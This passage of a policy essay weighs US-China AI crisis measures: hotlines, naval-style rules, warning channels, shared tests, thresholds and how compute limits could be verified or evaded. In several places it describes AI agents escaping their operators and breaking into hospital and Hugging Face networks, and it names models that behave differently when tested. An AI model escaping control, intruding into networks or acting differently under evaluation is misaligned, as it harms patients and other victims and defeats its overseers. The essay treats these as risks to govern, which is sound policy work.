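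Leaders also used the line to make threats and false claims. Two days after the *Liberty* message, Kosygin used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop advancing into Syria. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Leonid Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had invited his troops, although Soviet soldiers had just killed that government's leader. Both countries kept the line open anyway, because each wanted to be able to reach the other in a nuclear crisis.

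### Rules for warships

During the 1960s, American and Soviet ships often harassed each other. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past the aircraft carrier *Essex*, killing its crew. Any of these accidents could have led a captain to open fire.

The US and Soviet navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement and signed it in Moscow in May 1972. Ships had to keep clear of the other side's formations and use agreed signals to show what they were about to do. They could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships. Each side sent complaints through its naval attachés, and officers from both navies met every year to review them.

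Serious incidents became less common, and the agreement survived the invasion of Afghanistan and the tension of the early 1980s. It helped that the rules applied equally to two navies of similar strength. They also banned particular acts without limiting how many ships either side could have, so neither gave up any power by signing. Captains could see when the other side broke a rule, so inspections were unnecessary. The annual meetings were mostly private, and officers could admit a mistake there without embarrassing their government.

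The agreement was less effective against deliberate acts. In February 1988 two Soviet ships intentionally bumped the American warships *Yorktown* and *Caron* in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. The two governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there, a dispute that rules about safe seamanship could not settle.

An AI equivalent of the naval rules might be a short list of networks that neither country's agents may enter, such as those that run hospitals, power stations and nuclear weapons. Developers could also make agents identify themselves during tests, much as a ship signals its next turn. But the naval rules worked because captains obeyed orders, and an escaped agent is by definition not doing what its operators want. The AI rules would therefore have to apply to the companies, and could, for example, forbid them from testing an agent's hacking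 skills on a computer connected to the internet.

The United States and China have copied part of the naval model. In 2014, they added detailed rules for encounters between ships and aircraft to the 1998 agreement. But they have not protected the meetings from politics in the same way. China suspended them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*.

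### Calls that Beijing did not answer

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The damaged American plane landed on Hainan without permission, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers, but for hours nobody would take his calls. He first met a senior official about twelve hours after the collision.

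The two presidents had had a direct line since 1998, so equipment was not the problem. Many specialists think Chinese officials were unwilling to speak until their leaders had settled on a position, and those leaders were relying on an account from their own military, which blamed the American pilot. Nobody in Beijing had authority to listen to an explanation in the first hours, when one might have been most useful.

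In February 2023 China's leaders chose not to respond, unlike in 2001, when the Chinese system could not produce an answer quickly. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States, defence secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

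Some Chinese analysts defend this reluctance by comparing a hotline to a seat belt that encourages people to drive too fast. They argue that Washington will send more ships and spy planes close to China if it can always telephone afterwards, and that it may be more careful if it is unsure anyone will answer. This reasoning is weaker for AI accidents, because fear of an unanswered call might deter a government from sending an aircraft but won't stop an AI agent from escaping when nobody intended it to.

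Beijing has answered some calls. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, learned from intelligence reports that Chinese officials feared an American attack. He called General Li Zuocheng, his Chinese counterpart, and told him that none was coming. The two officers knew each other, and their staffs had arranged the call. The call also came before a crisis, so Li did not have to wait for his leaders to decide whom to blame.

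The record suggests that an AI channel should rely on written messages, which can be delivered even when the other side does not want to talk. The Chinese officials who receive them should have permission in advance to acknowledge a warning and ask technical questions. In 2013, Washington and Moscow agreed on similar channels for cyber incidents. Their technical teams could exchange details of malicious software, their nuclear risk centres could pass urgent questions at any hour, and a secure telephone line connected senior officials in the White House and the Kremlin. In October 2016, the Obama administration used the link between the nuclear centres to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Moscow received the message, but its hostile activity did not end.

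### False warnings

A government could order an attack and then use the warning channel to call it an accident. That claim would be easy to make, and Beijing would have good reason to doubt it if it came from Washington. The value of a warning depends largely on when it arrives.

Suppose Chinese investigators have found an intruder in a hospital's network, and officials are 74 percent sure that Washington sent it. Washington then warns them about an escaped agent before any damage is done and before it knows that they have found anything. Suppose a real accident would produce such an early warning half the time, because developers often notice too late, but a secret attack would produce one only 5 percent of the time, because the warning would ruin it. By Bayes' rule, their confidence falls to

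0.74 × 0.05 / (0.74 × 0.05 + 0.26 × 0.5) = 0.22

An early warning is convincing because an attacker would rarely send one. A claim that a company makes after the victim has discovered the attack is much less convincing, because an attacker would readily make the same claim.

If no warning comes, officials' confidence that the incident was deliberate rises from 74 to 84 percent. If the channel were more reliable and 90 percent of accidents produced an early warning, silence would raise their confidence to 96 percent. The numbers are invented, but the problem is real. A more reliable channel makes a country look guiltier when its developer has failed to notice an escape.

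Both sides can reduce this danger by using the channel for questions as well as warnings. Beijing could describe what it has found and ask whether an American company is responsible. Washington would need to be able to answer that it does not know yet and is checking. Beijing would have little reason to trust a denial sent after ten minutes, and if a denial turned out to be false, even a sincere one, Beijing would be less likely to believe the next message.

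### Secrets and leverage

Triolo thinks that the channel could be useful even when tensions are high, but that its survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A warning can reveal how capable an unreleased model is, and a reply can reveal how quickly the victim detected the incident. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet, since a report could lead to lawsuits or give a competitor useful information.

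Secrecy is a good reason to limit what a warning contains, but a weak reason to send no warning. The naval agreement worked without either side explaining how its ships were built. In the Chengdu case, the Chinese government will examine the traces the agent left in the hospital's computers whether or not Washington helps. Giving it a list of addresses and passwords might save patients and would reveal little more about the model.

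The duty would also be uneven. American companies run most of the leading models, so Washington would probably send more warnings than it received, at least at first. The Los Angeles Times suggested that China might plead weakness in AI talks to win concessions, and noted that Washington now thinks the agreement on China's entry into the World Trade Organization put American companies at a disadvantage. Beijing has less to gain from pleading weakness over a notification channel, because the channel requires the same thing of both countries and doesn't limit what either can build. The channel may also become more useful to the United States as Chinese models improve. Bessent said in the interview reported by Brown that some were 80 or 90 percent as powerful as American ones but had no guardrails. The channel would help little if someone ran such a model on private computers, since both governments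 might be unable to tell whose agent it was.

The most serious objection is that a government can withhold a warning, or refuse to receive one, to put pressure on the other. China showed in 2022 and 2023 that it will suspend contacts to express anger. A government has less reason to do either when an agent has escaped, because the agent may spread from the rival's networks back into its own. Keeping quiet would also be risky, because the accident would look like an attack if the rival later traced it. But during a confrontation over Taiwan, either government might see an advantage in having its rival distracted by failing hospitals.

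Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel reported by VOA that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. If he is right, it matters that the officials who run the channel, Bessent and He, are also negotiating tariffs, chips and rare earths. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times. If it collapses, the two may stop speaking just when an accident would be easiest to misread. If technical staff ran the channel instead and sent test messages every day, whatever the state of the trade talks, it would be harder for either government to cut it off without noticing the loss.

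## Agreements to limit AI development and how compliance could be checked

A warning channel leaves both countries free to build whatever they like. An agreement could limit how they develop AI, but each government would want proof that the other was complying. Verifying compliance is much easier for some limits than for others.

### Where the two countries' interests overlap

In August 2025 RAND's Michael Chase and William Marcellino examined where AGI would push the United States and China towards conflict, competition or cooperation. They considered five problems, which Longterm Wiki's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* lists in its summary of their paper:

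- wonder weapons that could overwhelm a rival's defences
- broad shifts in the balance of power
- the spread of weapons of mass destruction
- AI systems that act on their own
- instability

Chase and Marcellino concluded that neither country could manage the misuse of AGI alone, and that both would want to avoid a war caused by misunderstanding. They expected "at least some degree of cooperation" to leave both better off, according to a RAND newsletter that quoted them. They thought cooperation would take deliberate diplomacy, starting immediately.

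The United States and China have more reason to cooperate on some of these problems than on others. If China keeps a biological weapon out of terrorists' hands, the United States is safer and loses nothing. The same is mostly true of stopping an escaped AI agent. But a wonder weapon is valuable mainly because the rival doesn't have one, so a government that expects to get it first has little reason to give it up.

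According to Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), a later RAND paper starts from the premise that keeping open the option of cooperating with China serves American interests, and proposes five lines of effort for doing so. Washington might want to cooperate quickly after a serious accident, when it would be late to start designing tests or training inspectors.

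### Shared tests

The least demanding agreement would be to share methods for testing AI models, which Bessent has said the two sides expect to do. Engineers could compare their tests for whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen, or whether it behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Neither country would give up any model, and each could better understand the other's results.

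RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that a developer could use a test of hacking skills to train a model in those skills. Research into what happens inside a model has also occasionally led to more efficient designs, which are no safer but help developers who are short of chips, as Chinese ones are. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* adds that joint work can give a partner opportunities to do harm.

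The two sides could avoid much of this by sharing their testing methods but keeping the test questions to themselves. Explaining how to safely test an AI model for bioweapons knowledge reveals less than sharing a thousand good questions about pathogens.

Xiao recommends starting with exchanges on testing, agreement on basic terms, and exercises in which both countries work through the same imaginary accident, together or separately. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also recommends starting with a short list of technical problems, and leaving red lines and limits on releasing models until the two sides trust each other more. These small steps would do little to slow a race, but governments could take them now.

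### Common thresholds

A threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards or should not be released. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds but have no common benchmark. The two governments could agree on a few thresholds, for example by barring the release of any model that gives amateurs serious help with a biological weapon.

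American companies would lose sales while they waited for test results. China would have to limit its release of open-weight models, because users can strip out their safeguards and nobody can recall them. In return, each country would be safer from criminals using the other's models.

Thresholds for released models are fairly easy to check. American officials can download a Chinese model and test it, as the Commerce Department's centre did with DeepSeek, and Chinese researchers can find ways to use most American models. Neither country can test models that the other's companies have not released, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face mostly ran on an unreleased model.

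Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and act on the results, an agreement between leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". It argues that the turnover of American officials every four years makes this harder.

### A mutual slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, because current models are finally good enough to learn from. His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Last, democratic governments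 would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wants to begin with narrow agreements with China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These include a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A more ambitious agreement could set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Amodei would keep the chip controls, and he thinks a wider American lead over the next three to five years would make it easier to negotiate limits later. He does not want American companies to slow down while Chinese ones carry on. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

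Employees of AI companies made a similar appeal to governments in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Fist, Khan and colleagues responded for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They are not sure that slowing down would do more good than harm. They recommend first deciding how much automation of AI research is dangerous. If the industry passed that point, governments would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work. They also want the United States to speed up work on verification technology and lengthen its lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations.

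Trump rejected the slowdown to protect the American lead, according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), which cites Reuters. The Chinese reply that drew the most attention abroad came from the state newspaper China Daily. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, the newspaper accused the American companies of trying to hold back Chinese AI, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. But it also said the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone".

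China Daily's suspicion is understandable, because Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers and, under his plan, China would accept the most ambitious limits only after falling further behind. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci also doubted that China would negotiate after Amodei had called it a "grave danger".

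Any agreement to slow AI development has to settle what happens to the gap between the two countries. Suppose China is seven months behind and both countries halve their speed. China then needs fourteen months to reach the present American position, and it stays behind for as long as the agreement lasts. If both countries instead accept the same ceiling on AI capability, the United States stops when it reaches the ceiling, and its lead disappears once China catches up. Washington would therefore prefer that both countries halve their speed, while Beijing would prefer a shared ceiling.

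*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Tighter chip controls would be one such threat. This could give Beijing a reason to negotiate, but only if it believed that Washington would ease the pressure afterwards.

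### A ban on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's proposed ban on developing superintelligence would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be safe and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers. The United States and China would each give up the chance of permanent dominance, along with any medical and economic benefits of superintelligence, but neither would have to fear that the other would build it first.

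Roussel and colleagues use a model to explain why a state might want such a moratorium, but they acknowledge that a lack of verification could still prevent one. Public opinion may be less of an obstacle, at least in the United States. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. The figure doesn't show how many would still want a slowdown if it let China catch up.

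A ban would have to cover something inspectors can measure, such as the size of training runs, because they cannot measure the intelligence of a system that nobody has built. Such a ban would forbid some harmless systems and might miss a dangerous one that needed less computing than expected.

### What a rival can see from outside

Suppose an agreement prohibits training runs of more than 10^26 calculations, the size at which California's 2025 AI safety law begins to apply. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 calculations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. With its share of servers and cooling, it uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts. A run of the prohibited size would then take:

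| Number of chips | Time | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 140 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 9½ months | 14 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 1.4 megawatts |

The largest of these sites would use about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes, and its substations and cooling equipment would be very hard to miss in satellite images. The middle one could be mistaken for an ordinary commercial data centre. The smallest would be very hard to find, but it would take eight years, which is too long to matter in a race.

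A handful of companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands supply most of the advanced chips, memory and chipmaking machines, so inspectors could also record each chip when it leaves the factory and check later that it is where its owner says. This works badly for chips whose location is already unknown. CNAS's middle estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled to China. If they were all as fast as an H100 and worked together, they could complete the prohibited run in three weeks. China also makes its own chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories.

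### Checks inside a data centre

Counting chips does not show what they are used for. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed checking this by having each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would later give inspectors an account of the training, including the data and settings. The inspectors would repeat a small part of the training and compare the result with the snapshots. If the account was false, they would not match.

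Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If 1 percent of the chips at declared sites were doing prohibited work, checking 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). Sampling at declared sites would not reveal secret sites.

Response times could help to verify where chips are. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip responds to a coded message from a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 kilometres of the server. The round trip to a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds.

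Neither country trusts the other's hardware, however. In July 2025, after American politicians had proposed tracking exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied existed. Chinese officials would be reluctant to let American chips be used to monitor Chinese data centres, and American officials would be just as wary of Huawei's chips.

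Engineers from both countries could jointly design monitoring devices and attach them to the cables between servers. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so a device could detect the training without reading the data. In 2024 RAND researchers described a related idea, in which chips exchange data quickly within a small group but only slowly with chips outside it. Such a group could run a model for customers but would be poorly suited to training a large one.

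The devices need not be expensive. At a hypothetical price of $500 each, fitting them to a million chips would cost $500 million, less than 2 percent of the price of the chips themselves at $30,000 each. Time is a bigger problem, because engineers still have to build much of this equipment and let skilled attackers try to defeat it. Security features inside a chip also help only with new chips. If the world's computing power doubled every year, the chips in use today would still provide an eighth of it after three years.

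Researchers at Oxford University's Martin School studied verification in 2025, assuming that the states involved deeply distrusted each other. They concluded that many kinds of AI agreement could be verified, and that governments making a serious effort could have a good system within several years. That might be soon enough if AGI is decades away, but it would be too late on Brundage's timetable, which runs only to the end of 2027.

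### What stays hidden

Neither satellites nor chips can detect a new algorithm, and one that halves the computing needed to train a model can be sent by email. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 calculations to train now would take an eighth as many in two years, and 10,000 H100s could train it in about five weeks. The limit would therefore have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to cover more and more sites.

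It is also hard to check how a country uses a finished model. The same chips running the same permitted model could be used to serve customers or to do AI research. Developers also improve models by having them attempt millions of problems and rewarding the successes, and much of this training can run on chips in scattered data centres. Amodei's speed limit on recursive self-improvement would have to cover both AI research done by models and this kind of training. That makes it one of the hardest limits for rivals to verify, although it addresses one of the dangers that worry him most.

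An evaluator inside the company would have a much better chance of detecting violations. Amodei wants evaluators to have desks, badges and company laptops, according to The Indian Express. But Washington would not let a Chinese official work inside OpenAI, and Beijing would probably not want an American inside DeepSeek. Both might accept inspectors from a third country, though each would worry about whom those inspectors really worked for. Employees could also report violations, but a Chinese engineer who did so would take a far greater personal risk than an American.

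### Cheating

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China, unlike the United States, would cheat on an agreement to limit AI. They expect American law to make American companies comply and the Communist Party to make sure that Chinese companies do not. They cite Germany, which violated the Treaty of Versailles without serious consequences, and the Soviet Union, which had a poor record on arms control. They also consider AI impossible to inspect, because the same model can write both legal briefs and phishing campaigns. They propose instead to deny China and its allies chips, chipmaking tools and expertise.

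The alternative, keeping chips from China, requires some of the same information as an agreement, because the United States has to know where the chips are and who is using them. If smugglers and shell companies can evade inspectors, they can evade export controls too. An agreement could also give inspectors the right to enter Chinese data centres, which customs officers lack.

The Soviet record is also more mixed than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that broke the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. Six years was soon enough because one radar did not change the balance of power, but a secret AI project might change it in far less time.

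Imperfect checks can still make restraint more attractive. In the original stag hunt, a state should restrain itself only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Suppose that checks have a 50 percent chance of exposing cheating early enough for the other state to start racing too. If they do, each state gets 2; otherwise, the cheating state gets 3 and the other gets 0. On average, cheating is then worth 2.5 and being cheated is worth 1. With these checks, a state should restrain itself if it thinks its rival is more than 40 percent likely to do the same, down from 67 percent.

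Compliance checks can help even in a prisoner's dilemma where a state gets 4 for racing alone and 3 if both show restraint. If the chance of exposing a cheat in time is above 50 percent, a state that cheats while its rival complies gets less than 3 on average, so neither state gains by cheating.

Several weak checks could together reach that level. In 2025 RAND researchers described six methods. One uses security features inside chips, two use devices attached to chips, and three rely on people such as whistle-blowers. If each had a 30 percent chance of exposing a violation, the six together would have an 88 percent chance, provided that one trick could not defeat several of them. All these figures assume there is time to respond. A secret project that needed three years to produce an advantage would have to survive many inspections, but one that needed three months might face only a few.

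Governments can also choose limits they can already verify. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect tests from a distance. They left out underground tests, partly because Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections to allow. A first AI agreement could similarly cover only the largest training runs.

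### The American lead and the chip controls

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that China wants AI arms control because it is behind and could catch up by hurrying while everyone else slowed down. This is a serious objection to a shared cap on AI development, but a weak one to shared tests or a ban on releasing models that help with bioweapons.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country can influence whether its rival races. If American racing persuades Beijing to start a national project, the United States could lose its lead even without an agreement to limit development. RAND's work on race dynamics suggests that incentives will favour speed until the two governments can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the dangers, meaning that each recognises the risk and knows that the other does too. Shared tests could help build this common knowledge even if they revealed nothing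 new, because each side would see the other take the results seriously.

The American advantage may not last in any case. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that American and allied control over essential technologies such as chipmaking has a half-life of five to ten years. They see this as a reason to tighten the controls. If the estimates are right, it is also a reason to negotiate early, while the United States still has something to offer.

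Beijing may use safety talks to seek looser export controls, as it appeared to do in Geneva. Brookings recommends handling the controls separately. That is practical for an exchange of testing methods, which requires little of either side. It would be harder for an agreement to slow AI development, because China has less reason to accept new limits while it is already under American export controls.

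The United States could sell China more chips on the condition that they came with monitoring devices. It would give up part of its lead in computing in exchange for learning more about what Chinese data centres were doing. China would have to accept the scrutiny, which it might refuse to do after the dispute over the H20 chip.

### China's proposed organisation and the countries left out

On 26 July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Dodge and Hochberg see it as a rival to the British and American institutes that test frontier models, and as a way for Beijing to write the rules, acquire technology and slow down the leader in AI. They compare it to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, which spread nuclear knowledge that some countries later used in weapons programmes.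 They disclose in a note that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section of their article containing this argument, based on a conversation with one of them.

China could still write AI rules if the United States stayed away from WAICO. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, expects China to gain influence in international organisations as Washington dismisses global governance of AI, though he thinks the organisations may matter less. Trump's AI Action Plan directs American agencies to counter Chinese influence in such bodies, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. That would be hard to do without attending their meetings. The two countries could also agree to inspect each other's data centres without involving WAICO.

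Other governments have reasons to worry about a deal between Washington and Beijing. Kumari writes that countries outside the contest could have less influence over the rules. The United States and China together have about nine-tenths of the world's AI computing, and the European Union has about 5 percent, according to The Korea Times. A bilateral agreement would therefore cover most AI computing at first. If it limited training only within the two countries, a company could move its largest runs to the Gulf or South-East Asia, and the share outside the agreement would grow.

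The United States and China would need other countries' help to check compliance. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to report what their factories produce, and Malaysia would have to let inspectors into its data centres. Smaller countries might provide inspectors both sides could tolerate. In return, these countries' governments could ask to see test results for the American and Chinese models that their hospitals and banks use.
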